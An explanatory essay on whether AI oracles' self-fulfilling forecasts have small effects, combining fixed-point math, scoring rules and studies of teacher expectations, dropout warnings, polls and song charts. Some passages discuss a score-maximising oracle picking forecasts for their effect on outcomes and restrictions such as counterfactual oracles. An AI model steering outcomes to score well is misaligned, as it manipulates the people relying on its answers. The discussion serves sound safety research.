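# Are the self-fulfilling effects of AI oracles small? The skeptical arguments and the replies

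## What is a self-fulfilling forecast, and what would make its effect "small"?

An AI oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. AI safety researchers discuss oracles as a cautious alternative to systems that act directly on the world. The reference entry *Oracle AI* reports the conclusion that oracles are probably safer than general AI systems that are free to act. A recent version of the idea is the "Scientist AI" programme of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which aims to build a system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

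Many of the questions people would like to ask an oracle are about the future, and people act on forecasts. If their actions affect the event being forecast, the announcement is one of its causes, and the oracle has changed the world just by answering. A *performative forecast* is a forecast whose announcement changes the probability of the event it is about. Skeptics think this effect is small for any oracle people are likely to build. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "small" means.

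### A founder asks for the odds

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the start-up receives. Suppose that announcing 10% would make the chance of success 10%, and announcing 90% would make it 90%. Announcing 80% also works, "but only precariously". All three answers would be accurate, and the founder's question doesn't settle which one a system without goals should give.

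The *reaction function* f gives the probability f(p) of an event after a forecast p is announced. The *baseline* is the event's probability if nobody announces a forecast. A *consistent forecast* is still correct after its announcement, so f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. The *slope* of f is how much the event's probability changes per unit change in the forecast. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by two, the slope is 0.2. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest absolute value of the slope.

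The table compares the founder's case with a drug trial and a busy road. The founder's three consistent forecasts come from Heitzig; the other numbers are illustrative.

| Announced forecast | Chance the start-up succeeds | Chance the drug passes its trial | Chance the road jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 82% |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 30% | 32% | 50% |
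| 80% | 80% | 35% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 18% |

The drug trial is the kind of case skeptics have in mind. Moving the forecast from 10% to 90% shifts the chance of a pass by only eight points, a slope of 0.1, and the only consistent forecast is the baseline. In the traffic case, drivers who expect a jam take another route, so the slope is negative (−0.8) and the only consistent forecast is 50%. The start-up has a gentle slope at low forecasts and a steep one around 80%, which is why 80% is unstable. If the forecaster announces 79%, the true chance is somewhat below 79%, and repeatedly revising the forecast to match will make it fall to 10%. Starting from 81%, the same revisions will make it rise to 90%.

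Developers also need a way to score an oracle's forecasts. They usually choose a *proper scoring rule*, under which honesty gives the best expected score, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic rule, which gives a forecast p the score 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For an event with a fixed 30% chance, announcing 30% scores 0.79 on average, while announcing 10% or 50% scores 0.75. In the founder's case, however, the forecast does affect the outcome. Announcing 10% or 90% scores 0.91 on average, and announcing 80% scores 0.84. The rule therefore gives the same score to the forecast that makes her failure likely and the one that makes her success likely, and a lower score to the 80% forecast, which is just as honest.

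### Merton, Popper and the proofs of 1954

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts back to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that prompts new behaviour which then makes the belief true. He illustrated it with an invented bank run. As Biggs (2011) explains in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws money, which makes the next depositor more inclined to believe it, and this continues until the withdrawals make the bank insolvent. Merton had already described the opposite case in 1936, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a belief leads to behaviour that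 makes it untrue, as with the road in the table.

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper called the phenomenon the "Oedipus effect". Biggs treats this as a new name for Merton's idea. King and Mertens take the term to cover any effect of a prediction on the thing predicted, which would make it an early name for performativity in general.

A published forecast of human affairs can be correct even if it influences the event it is about. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this was impossible, but as Heitzig recounts, two 1954 papers proved otherwise, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability a graph is enough. When f(p) is plotted against p, a forecast is consistent wherever the curve meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve cannot be below the diagonal at a forecast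 of 0% or above it at 100%, because probabilities cannot fall outside that range. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

Without the condition about breaks, a consistent forecast may not exist. Suppose every driver avoids the road as soon as the forecast reaches 50%, so that the chance of a jam is 90% for any forecast below 50% and 10% for any forecast of 50% or more. Then no forecast is correct once announced. When a consistent forecast does exist, the proof doesn't limit how many others there are or give any reason to expect one near the baseline.

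People disagree about whether "consistent" and "self-fulfilling" should mean the same thing. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is consistent, since it is still correct after it is announced, but the sun would have risen whatever anyone had announced. Biggs excludes such cases by requiring that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Another way to exclude them is to require at least two consistent forecasts, or something close to that, before calling any of them self-fulfilling. This requirement gives the intuitive answer for the sunrise and the founder, but it also excludes the road, where there is only one consistent forecast and the oracle's influence is large.

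Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. Depositors in a panic, for example, do not realise that the panic is what sinks the bank. The founder's investors might understand that their money follows the forecast and that success follows their money. Hers would then not be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Biggs's sense, even though the oracle would affect her company just as much. For the dispute about oracles, it seems better to ask whether the number is right once people have read it (consistency) and whether the announcement affected the event (performativity), and to use "self-fulfilling prophecy" loosely for both.

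### Three meanings of "small"

Someone who calls the effect of a forecast small may mean that the outcome stays close to its baseline, that the announced number is nearly right (f(p) is close to p), or that the oracle has no choice between different futures. Any one of these can easily be true without the others. People probably confuse them because all three are true in examples like the drug trial with 30% announced.

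If the oracle announces that the founder has a 90% chance of success, the forecast is exactly right, but her chance is now 65 points above its baseline. An announcement of 10% would have been just as accurate. In the road example, 50% is the only consistent forecast. It is also exactly right, but announcing it lowers the chance of a jam by 40 points, from a baseline of 90%. If the oracle had announced the baseline instead, the forecast would have missed by 72 points.

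A forecast can also be very inaccurate even when it barely affects the outcome. If a poorly informed oracle gives the drug a 90% chance, it shifts the result by six percentage points but misses by 54. An oracle can also have a choice between accurate forecasts even when its effect is small. Suppose an election has a baseline of 50%, and any forecast between 49% and 51% would come true. All of those forecasts are accurate and close to the baseline, but by choosing among them the oracle can still determine the result within a two-point range. That is hardly alarming for one election, but it might be over thousands of important questions.

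People are most likely to mistake accuracy for a small effect, because accuracy is what they check. But an excellent track record is poor evidence that an oracle has little effect on the world. King and Mertens stress that self-fulfilling predictions produce no error signal. Because the prediction comes true, nothing prompts the people or machines involved to correct it. One of their examples is software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send extra patrols to the predicted area, the patrols record more crime than they otherwise would have, and the prediction looks accurate whether or not the underlying amount of crime has changed.

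Slope is a better measure of influence than accuracy, but it only compares one announcement with another, so it misses the difference between making an announcement and making none. If a regulator published the odds of a particular bank failing, depositors might panic because the odds were published and pay little attention to the figure. The slope would then be near zero, even though the chance of failure would be much higher than if the regulator had published nothing.

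### The skeptical case

The skeptics' position comes down to four claims.

In the comments under Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, readers argued that most forecasts barely affect what they predict. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote this 2012 critique of an organisation concerned with risks from AI. One commenter proposed that an oracle should forecast as if it were about to return a blank page. The commenter granted that such forecasts would sometimes be wrong once somebody read them, but thought that answers about people's lives would usually depend little on whether the person received an answer or a blank page. Another doubted that a single number could have much effect, but was less sure about a great many numbers. Elsewhere, supporters of oracles that do not look for self-confirming answers hope that any accidental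 self-confirmation will be small enough to ignore. These are hunches, possibly good ones, offered without measurements.

Skeptics claim that usually only one forecast would stay true once announced. If announcements hardly affect the outcome, the reaction curve is nearly flat and meets the diagonal once, so an oracle that must give a consistent forecast has only one option. Heitzig asserts the opposite, that several forecasts usually meet the consistency requirement. The founder example shows that this can happen, but because the example was constructed, it can't show how often it happens and doesn't support either side's claim about the usual case.

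On this argument, the one remaining forecast is harmless because it will be close to the baseline, so announcing it will leave the world roughly as it was. This holds for the drug trial but not for the road. The argument also assumes that the oracle will announce the consistent forecast. A *score-maximising oracle*, which picks the answer with the best expected score after accounting for the answer's own effect on the outcome, may have a reason to announce something else.

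Restricting who reads an oracle's answers, or what those answers can contain, deals with whatever self-fulfilling effect is left. A *counterfactual oracle* is scored only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it forecasts what would happen if the answer went unread. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* claims that this kind of training, in which only an automated system ever sees the answers, eliminates the problem of self-confirming predictions, but it also lists other problems that the design does not solve. A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. Some people would confine oracles to formal questions, such as those of mathematics, where nobody's reaction can change the truth.

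The commenter with the blank page also suggested that the oracle work out both forecasts, the unread one and the one that allows for readers, and attach a warning whenever they differ by more than some threshold. This is close to a direct test of whether the effect is small. The drug trial would pass it, but the road would not, and drivers would then react to the warning too. Heitzig's more basic objection to forecasting the unread world is that whoever has read the answer is no longer in that world, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong one. A counterfactual oracle can remove the choice between futures, but its forecast can still be far off and still change the outcome a lot.

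### The case against

Opponents start from the oracle's reputation. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so either forecast would come true. To pick the one that is better for humanity, the oracle would need good values of its own, and people turned to oracles partly to avoid having to supply those. The same essay points to live prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a research or romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect who contacts them.

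The strongest form of the objection applies to oracles in general. King and Mertens point out that a prediction has no effect until somebody treats it as credible, and they list what can lead people to do so: the predictor's reputation, a situation that calls for deference, the sight of others relying on the prediction, or a procedure designed to use it. A very accurate oracle would have all of these. In Heitzig's account, people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer, so its influence is its purpose and not a defect. On this view, the accuracy that makes an oracle worth building also makes the slope steep. Evidence from pollsters and economists whom the public only half believes would then understate the effect, which would be largest for the most consequential decisions.

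This argument has a gap, and much of the disagreement is about it. A forecast can change what people do without changing the event it predicts. Someone who reads a perfect weather forecast takes an umbrella, but the chance of rain doesn't change, so the slope is zero even if everyone trusts the forecaster completely. Trust in a forecast affects the outcome only when the people who read it can together change what it predicts, as the founder's investors can.

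## How much have human and statistical forecasts changed what they predict?

A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may offer harder work, more attention or more patience, and the pupil's scores may rise as a result. Researchers have been trying to measure that rise since the 1960s. Others have studied the effects of computer-generated dropout warnings, election forecasts and music charts. These studies rarely report a slope, because that requires knowing how far both the forecast and the outcome moved. In several cases, though, the published figures are good enough for a rough estimate.

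### Classrooms

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, an elementary school principal, gave the pupils of one American school an ordinary IQ test under an invented name, the Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition. They told the teachers that the test could identify children about to spurt ahead intellectually, and gave them the names of about a fifth of the pupils, picked at random. In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), they reported that the 65 listed children gained 12.2 IQ points over the following year, while 255 other children gained 8.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in a hundred tries.

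Nearly all of the 3.8-point advantage came from the youngest children. The seven listed first-graders gained 15.4 points more than their classmates, and the twelve listed second-graders gained 9.5 more. In the other four grades the advantage ranged from −0.7 to 3.4 points. Among first- and second-graders, 47% of the listed children gained at least 20 points, against 19% of the rest. If these results are reliable, the prophecy had a very large effect, but they rest on the scores of 19 children, as Wineburg (1987) pointed out. Critics at the time also noted that small children's scores on a written test depend heavily on their willingness to try the questions, and that the teachers gave the final test themselves, knowing which children were on the list.

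Rosenthal himself tried to repeat the experiment with Judy Evans in two middle-class schools in a small Midwestern town, and found no advantage in total IQ for the listed children. On the reasoning part of the test, the listed boys did better than the other boys and the listed girls did worse than the other girls, the reverse of the pattern at the first school. Rosenthal and Jacobson disclosed this in a footnote and had no explanation for it. The reversal might reflect a real difference between the schools, but noise can also produce such reversals when researchers divide a modest sample by sex, grade and type of test.

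Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, pooled 18 experiments of this kind. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or between one and two IQ points, and individual results ranged from −0.13 to 0.55. The results varied mostly with how long the teachers had known the children before the researchers gave the teachers the false information. In the four experiments where teachers had not yet met their pupils, the average effect was 0.32 standard deviations, or close to five IQ points. When teachers had known their pupils for one week, it was 0.26. In the eight experiments where teachers had known the children for more than two weeks, it was about zero (−0.04).

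The likely reason is that teachers who know a child don't believe the list. In one of the late-starting experiments, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the named children to improve, and some explained that they already knew the children and their backgrounds. A forecast can't influence a reader who doesn't believe it, so an average over all 18 experiments mixes trials that tested a forecast's influence with trials in which the teachers didn't believe the forecast.

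Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to work harder at the deception, so the pattern Raudenbush found may be due to the stronger treatment rather than the early start. One researcher falsified past grades and earlier teachers' ratings as well as IQ scores, and in another experiment the principal met each teacher individually to stress how much the results mattered. The larger experiments also found smaller effects, although the relationship with acquaintance remained when Raudenbush adjusted for sample size. The results by grade favour the explanation from belief. The effect was clear in grades one and two, faded in grades three to six, and returned in grade seven, when children moved to a new school whose teachers had little contact with the old ones. It should not have returned if the cause was that younger children are more impressionable.

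Outside experiments, nobody gives teachers false information, and they form expectations from what they see. This makes the influence of those expectations much harder to measure, since a teacher who expects a child to do well is usually right. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are typically small and more likely to fade than to build up over the years. Slightly over a third of the replications of the original experiment had found a statistically significant effect, which is far more than chance would produce but well below what the experiment's reputation suggests. They also thought expectations may predict results more because teachers judge accurately than because the expectations influence children.

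Jussim's book chapter *Teacher Expectations* collects effect sizes from studies of naturally formed expectations. They range from 0 to 0.4, with most between 0.10 and 0.20. The simple average is 0.17, but it falls to 0.07 when larger studies count for more. The correlation between sample size and effect size is −0.71. Jussim's explanation is that journals seldom publish null results and a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so published small studies disproportionately overestimate the effect. This seems right, and it makes 0.07 the better guess.

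Teachers' expectations have a larger effect on pupils who belong to stigmatised groups or have a record of low achievement. Biggs describes data from Michigan schools in which the effect for African American students was 1.35 standard deviations. Moving from the lowest teacher expectation to the highest would have raised such a student's predicted mathematics grade from C to B+. Comparing the two ends of the scale exaggerates the effect of an ordinary difference of opinion between teachers, but the effect is still far larger than for students in general. In the same data, high expectations helped students more than low expectations hurt them. Jussim's chapter cites several other studies that found the opposite, and Jussim considers it unclear whether these self-fulfilling prophecies do more good or harm overall.

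### What happens when the same child changes teacher

Economists have since used much larger samples. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) uses records from North Carolina, where teachers rated every child's mastery of mathematics and reading on a four-level scale. They gave these ratings just after the state's end-of-year tests, before seeing the results. The data cover 2007 to 2013 and contain about 2.5 million observations, each for one child in one subject and year. The tests are multiple choice and teachers don't mark them, so a teacher who favours a child can't award a better score.

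In the raw data, a child whom the teacher rated one level higher scored 0.84 standard deviations higher on the test. Almost all of that difference reflects teachers' knowledge of their pupils. To find the part that expectations caused, Hill and Jones used the fact that some teachers habitually rate children more generously than others do. They estimated each teacher's optimism from pupils taught in other years, so that the current class couldn't affect the estimate, and they allowed for the teacher's record of raising scores. They followed individual children through the grades as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers. If expectations matter, a child should do a little better than usual in years with more optimistic teachers.

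Raising a teacher's expectation by one level raised the child's score by 0.067 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.006. Less than a tenth of the raw association was therefore self-fulfilling, which supports Jussim and Harber's suspicion about accuracy. As a check, Hill and Jones ran the same calculation on the expectations of the child's *next* teacher, which can't have influenced a test the child had already taken, and found an effect of only 0.008. The method still can't rule out that optimistic teachers differ in some other way, such as warmth, that helps children directly and that the teachers' past results don't capture. If so, the effect of expectations is even smaller than estimated.

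A year later the gain had gone. The estimated effect of last year's expectation on this year's score was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.009. But among the roughly 3% of children who kept the same teacher for a second year, the expectation the teacher reported at the end of the first year raised the second year's score by about 0.18 standard deviations. This estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.10. Hill and Jones suggest that an earlier expectation is less accurate and so leaves more room for influence. Another possibility is that an expectation affects a child only while the teacher who holds it is teaching them.

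Rosenthal proposed four ways a teacher's expectation might affect a child. The teacher may create a warmer atmosphere for promising children, give them feedback on their work instead of their behaviour, set them harder material, or give them more chances to succeed. A 1985 meta-analysis, which Hill and Jones summarise, found the strongest links for the warmer atmosphere and the harder material. All four require the teacher to keep treating the child differently, so it isn't surprising that the effect fades when the child changes teachers.

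Forecasts may have longer-lasting effects when they concern bigger decisions. Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyungmin Kang studied a national survey in which two teachers of the same high school student each said whether they expected the student to complete college. Both teachers should have had roughly the same evidence, so the researchers used their disagreements to separate the effect of an expectation from the student's real prospects. Hill and Jones report that students whose teachers expected them to finish college were more likely to finish it as a result. Most teachers were too optimistic, and more so about white students than about black students. So if the causal estimate is right, teachers' expectations raised white students' chances of finishing college more than black students'. The skeptical reading of the classroom literature, that effects are small and soon disappear,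 fits test scores better than it fits college degrees.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The forecasts discussed so far were teachers' opinions or false test results that researchers planted. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, a statistical system, is closer to an oracle. Since 2012 it has used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades five to eight to estimate the probability that the pupil will graduate from high school on time. Schools can look up the scores online, with a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools help high-risk students first but doesn't require it.

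A dropout warning is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. If a school responds to a high-risk label with tutoring or counselling that works, the student graduates and the prediction turns out wrong. A successful system therefore has a negative slope, as the busy road did, because predicting a higher risk makes dropping out less likely. If the curve is flat, the warnings don't change how likely students are to drop out, so they are useless even if they are accurate.

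Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, first checked the system's accuracy on about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. The system therefore ranks students well, but it underestimates their chances of graduating. White students with a predicted graduation probability of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. The estimated effects of the warnings are far too small to explain this gap of some 45 percentage points.

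To estimate those effects, Perdomo and colleagues used the way the system assigns its labels. It gives each student a score with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. The student gets a high-risk label if the top of that range falls below 0.785, and a moderate label if the range includes 0.785. Two students whose ranges top out at 0.784 and 0.786 are practically the same in every respect the system can detect, but only the first has a high-risk label. Comparing many such students on either side of the cutoff is almost as good as assigning the labels at random. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label probably caused the jump. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

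Getting a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), based on 1,888 students close to the cutoff. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1), based on 2,746 students. Both estimates are in the direction the state hoped for, but both are also compatible with no effect. Perdomo and colleagues included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, so districts that ignored it completely can't explain the weak result, though logging on doesn't mean that staff acted on what they read.

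An increase of nearly five percentage points in the graduation rate would still be worthwhile, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data can't distinguish an effect of that size from zero. Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have found little benefit. In one, which covered 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, schools that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year and no measurable change in suspensions or low grades.

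Perdomo and colleagues offer two explanations that matter beyond Wisconsin. Schools may lack the guidance and money to turn a warning into effective help, so even a counsellor who believes every score can do little. The scores may also add little new information. Within a given school environment, individual characteristics only slightly improve a prediction based on facts about the school and district, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Staff at those schools presumably don't need software to know that their students are at risk. The teachers who ignored the list also did so because they already knew the children, although in Wisconsin the forecasts were true.

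### Polls and election forecasts

An election forecast has far more readers than a list of promising pupils, and together those readers decide the result. The forecast may lead people to join the side that looks likely to win, which would make it self-fulfilling, or lead the favourite's supporters to decide that their votes aren't needed, which would make it self-defeating. Most of the experiments are about turnout, and the usual theory is that people are more likely to vote if they think the race is close.

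Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, tested whether expecting a close race makes people more likely to vote. During the 2010 US elections for governor, they asked voters how close they expected the race to be, showed some a poll with a narrow gap and others a poll with a wide one, and asked again. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections also found little relationship between turnout and how close the polls showed the race to be.

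Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls moved people's beliefs. Their participants greatly overestimated the chance of a very close election, even after seeing the polls. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They criticise some earlier field experiments for comparing messages that stressed closeness with messages about something else, so that the wording may have mattered as much as any change in belief. The dispute is unresolved, but it concerns the effect of a single message on people who hear about the election from many other sources.

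Polls usually report vote shares, but since 2008 American news outlets have increasingly published the probability that a candidate will win, which is the sort of number an oracle would give. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found in experiments that such forecasts make people more certain about the result, confuse many of them and reduce turnout. In a national survey experiment about an imaginary race, people were substantially more confident of the winner when they saw a probability than when they saw the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. The evidence on turnout is weaker because it comes from a behavioural game, a simplified stand-in for an election. According to Pew Research Center, very high or very low probabilities reduced voting in that game. It is uncertain whether real voters would stay at home for the same reason, and the results of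 Gerber and colleagues give some reason to doubt it.

The strongest field evidence of an effect comes from French overseas territories. Because of time differences, some of them voted after exit polls from mainland France had made the result public, until a change in the law ended this. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Rebecca Morton, Daniel Muller and colleagues compared elections before and after the change. They estimated that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made people who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner. This effect is much larger than any in the American field experiments. An obvious possible reason is that the exit polls were more credible, since they were published after the mainland had voted and were barely forecasts at all.

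But the exit polls could hardly have changed who won, since most of the country had voted by the time they appeared. Like a weather forecast that leads people to carry umbrellas, they changed what people did but had little effect on the event they predicted. The 11 points are therefore not a slope, which would show how a forecast published *before* the vote changes the probability of victory. None of these studies measured that.

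A candidate's probability of winning can be very sensitive to small changes in the vote. Suppose a candidate's expected vote share is 52%, with a standard deviation of three points, which gives about a 75% chance of winning. If complacency among supporters lowers the expected share to 51%, the chance falls to about 63%. So if announcing 75% instead of 50% lowered the candidate's share by one point, the chance of winning would fall by almost half as much as the announced probability rose, a slope of almost −0.5. A political scientist might reasonably call a one-point effect on the vote small, and a turnout experiment could easily miss it, but it would make the published probability wrong by about 12 percentage points.

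Complacency is more likely to change an election's result if it affects one candidate's supporters more than the other's. If both candidates lose the same proportion of their voters, turnout falls but the result stays the same. Westwood and colleagues found that probabilistic forecasts are especially prominent in outlets with liberal audiences, so any drop in turnout the forecasts cause might be larger among liberals. But they studied who publishes such forecasts and how people respond to them in experiments, and didn't test whether a forecast has ever changed the winner of an election.

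### Songs with false rankings

People use popularity charts as they use forecasts, as a guide to what they will like, though the charts aren't strictly forecasts. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts set up a website where visitors could listen to songs by real bands, download them, and see how many times each had been downloaded. Partway through, in one version of the site, they reversed the ranking, so that visitors saw the least popular song listed as the most popular.

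Biggs recounts that the false ranking greatly changed visitors' behavior. Songs that earlier visitors had passed over became more popular, and songs they had liked became less popular. The false ranking could also sustain itself, because each download it produced raised the count that later visitors saw. One teacher's private opinion has no such feedback loop. If visitors had relied only on the chart, the inverted order might have lasted indefinitely.

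Over time the very best songs climbed back up the chart, because visitors could listen before they downloaded and some preferred what they heard to what the chart recommended. Biggs mentions this recovery only for the very best songs. Listeners have less reason to overrule the chart for a song that is only somewhat better than its neighbours, so the false order could persist for much longer among such songs. For forecasts in general, correction seems to depend on whether people can check what was forecast. Listeners can sample a song in a minute, but the founder's investors can't examine the company that would have existed if they had invested.

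### How steep were the slopes?

The North Carolina figures are the easiest to convert into a slope, meaning the change in outcome per unit change in forecast. Children whom teachers rated one level higher scored 0.84 standard deviations higher, so raising a teacher's expectation by one level amounts to forecasting a score 0.84 standard deviations higher. The higher expectation raised scores by 0.067 standard deviations, which gives a slope of about 0.08. For children who kept the same teacher, the slope is about 0.2.

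Hardly anyone in the experiments with false lists measured how much the teachers' expectations changed, so we have to guess. With an effect of 0.32 standard deviations, about 63% of the listed children would outscore the median child who wasn't on the list, compared with 50% if the list had no effect. If the list was equivalent to announcing that each listed child had a 90% chance of doing so, the forecast rose by 40 percentage points and the outcome by 13, a slope of about 0.3.

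In Wisconsin, a counsellor going by the system's record would expect 83% of students labelled moderate risk to graduate, and about 70% of those labelled high risk. Changing a student's label from moderate to high raised their actual chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 points, so the slope of actual against expected graduation is roughly −0.4.

| Forecast | Change in forecast | Change in outcome | Rough slope |
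|---|---|---|---|
| False lists, all 18 experiments (Raudenbush) | +40 points (assumed) | +4 points | 0.1 |
| False lists, teachers who had not met the pupils (Raudenbush) | +40 points (assumed) | +13 points | 0.3 |
| Teachers' own expectations (Hill and Jones) | +0.84 standard deviations | +0.067 standard deviations | 0.08 |
| Dropout label, low to moderate (Perdomo and colleagues) | −14 points | +2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1) | −0.2 (−0.5 to 0.2) |
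| Dropout label, moderate to high (Perdomo and colleagues) | −13 points | +4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.15) |

The evidence here gives fair support to the skeptics' claim that most forecasts barely move outcomes, particularly for test scores, where the best estimate is also the smallest. The single-digit effect on graduation in Wisconsin is weaker support than it sounds, because the change of label was itself a modest change of forecast, and the interval runs from a slight effect in the wrong direction to a slope of −0.9. Perdomo and colleagues did not show that the warnings work, but their result doesn't rule it out.

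Opponents can reply that people only half believed these forecasts. The slope depends on two factors, how far an announcement moves the reader's belief and how far a change in belief moves the outcome. The false lists had no effect when teachers had reason to doubt them and a moderate effect when they didn't, which suggests that the result depended mostly on how far the lists changed teachers' beliefs. Research on placebos supports this. Biggs cites a meta-analysis in which placebos reduced pain by 0.27 standard deviations in clinical trials, where patients know they may be getting a dummy treatment. The reduction was 0.85 in experiments where researchers told people they were receiving an effective painkiller. The two sets of studies differ in other ways, but a threefold difference is hard to dismiss. Biggs concludes that experiments on belief generally give a lower bound on what belief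 can do.

The reply doesn't apply to Hill and Jones's result, however. Their teachers were acting on their own expectations, which they presumably believed, rather than on somebody else's forecast, and the slope was still only 0.08. A child's test score depends on ability, family and years of earlier schooling, which limits how much one teacher's belief can change it in a year.

The classroom evidence can't show what happens when the same forecast reaches everyone whose actions matter, because the North Carolina ratings stayed with the teacher. An oracle's estimate of a child's prospects might also reach the parents, the next school, the college admissions office and the child, and their reactions could add up or reinforce one another, as the song downloads did. Studies of forecasts with many readers give only weak evidence for either side, since they found conflicting effects on turnout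 and, for the songs, a large effect that partly corrected itself.

The forecasts from teachers, pollsters and Wisconsin's software were meant to be accurate, or at least weren't chosen for the reactions they would produce. Rosenthal and Jacobson did want a reaction, but they picked the children at random. The figures in the table are therefore averages over whichever children were on a list or near a threshold. An average can be far below the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope on the curve. For African American students in the Michigan data, going from the lowest teacher expectation to the highest made a difference of more than a full letter grade. None of the forecasters in these studies had a reason to concentrate on cases like these, but a forecaster that gained from large reactions would.

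## Does weak influence leave only one forecast that can come true?

Skeptics claim that usually only one forecast would stay true once announced, and a short proof supports them. If the Lipschitz constant L is below 1, meaning that changing the forecast always changes the event's probability by less than the forecast itself changed, then there is exactly one consistent forecast. This is the skeptics' best mathematical argument, and it is correct. But the one consistent forecast can still be far from the baseline, and the modest slopes found in schools don't establish that L is below 1.

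### Why a gentle curve meets the diagonal once

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply two standard theorems to oracles. Brouwer's, which the 1954 papers used, guarantees a consistent forecast when the reaction curve has no breaks. Banach's guarantees that there is only one if L is below 1. For a single probability the proof takes a few lines. Suppose p and q are both consistent, so that f(p) = p and f(q) = q. By the definition of L, the two outcomes can be at most L times as far apart as the two forecasts, so

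|p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q|.

If L is below 1, this can hold only when the distance between p and q is zero, which makes them the same forecast.

Banach's theorem also provides a way to find the fixed point. One announces any forecast, works out the probability that results, announces that probability instead, and repeats. Each correction reduces the error to at most L times its previous size. An oracle might do this without anyone intending it. The forum essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that moves towards a fixed point because, each time people ask for a new prediction, it takes into account their response to the last one.

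By the same equation, an oracle can choose between two very different futures only if its announcements move the outcome one for one, on average, across the gap between them. If forecasts of 10% and 90% are both consistent, for example, both the forecasts and the outcomes are 80 points apart, so the average slope is exactly 1. The rough slopes from classrooms and from Wisconsin's dropout warnings were between 0.08 and 0.4 in size. If those figures are typical of every part of the curve, the skeptics are right that only one forecast is consistent, and Heitzig is wrong to expect several in the usual case.

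The condition on L is stricter than uniqueness requires. A curve that falls from left to right can't have an average slope of 1 between any two points, so it has at most one consistent forecast, however steep it is. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, the busy road would still have only one, but repeated correction would no longer converge to it. With a slope of −1.5, a forecast one point above the consistent one produces an outcome 1.5 points below it. Using that outcome as the next forecast produces an outcome 2.25 points above it, and the errors keep growing until they reach the limits of the scale.

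### A bank with three possible futures

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which L is above 1. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so those are the consistent forecasts.

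| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.04 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 1 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.225 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 1.03 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.27 |

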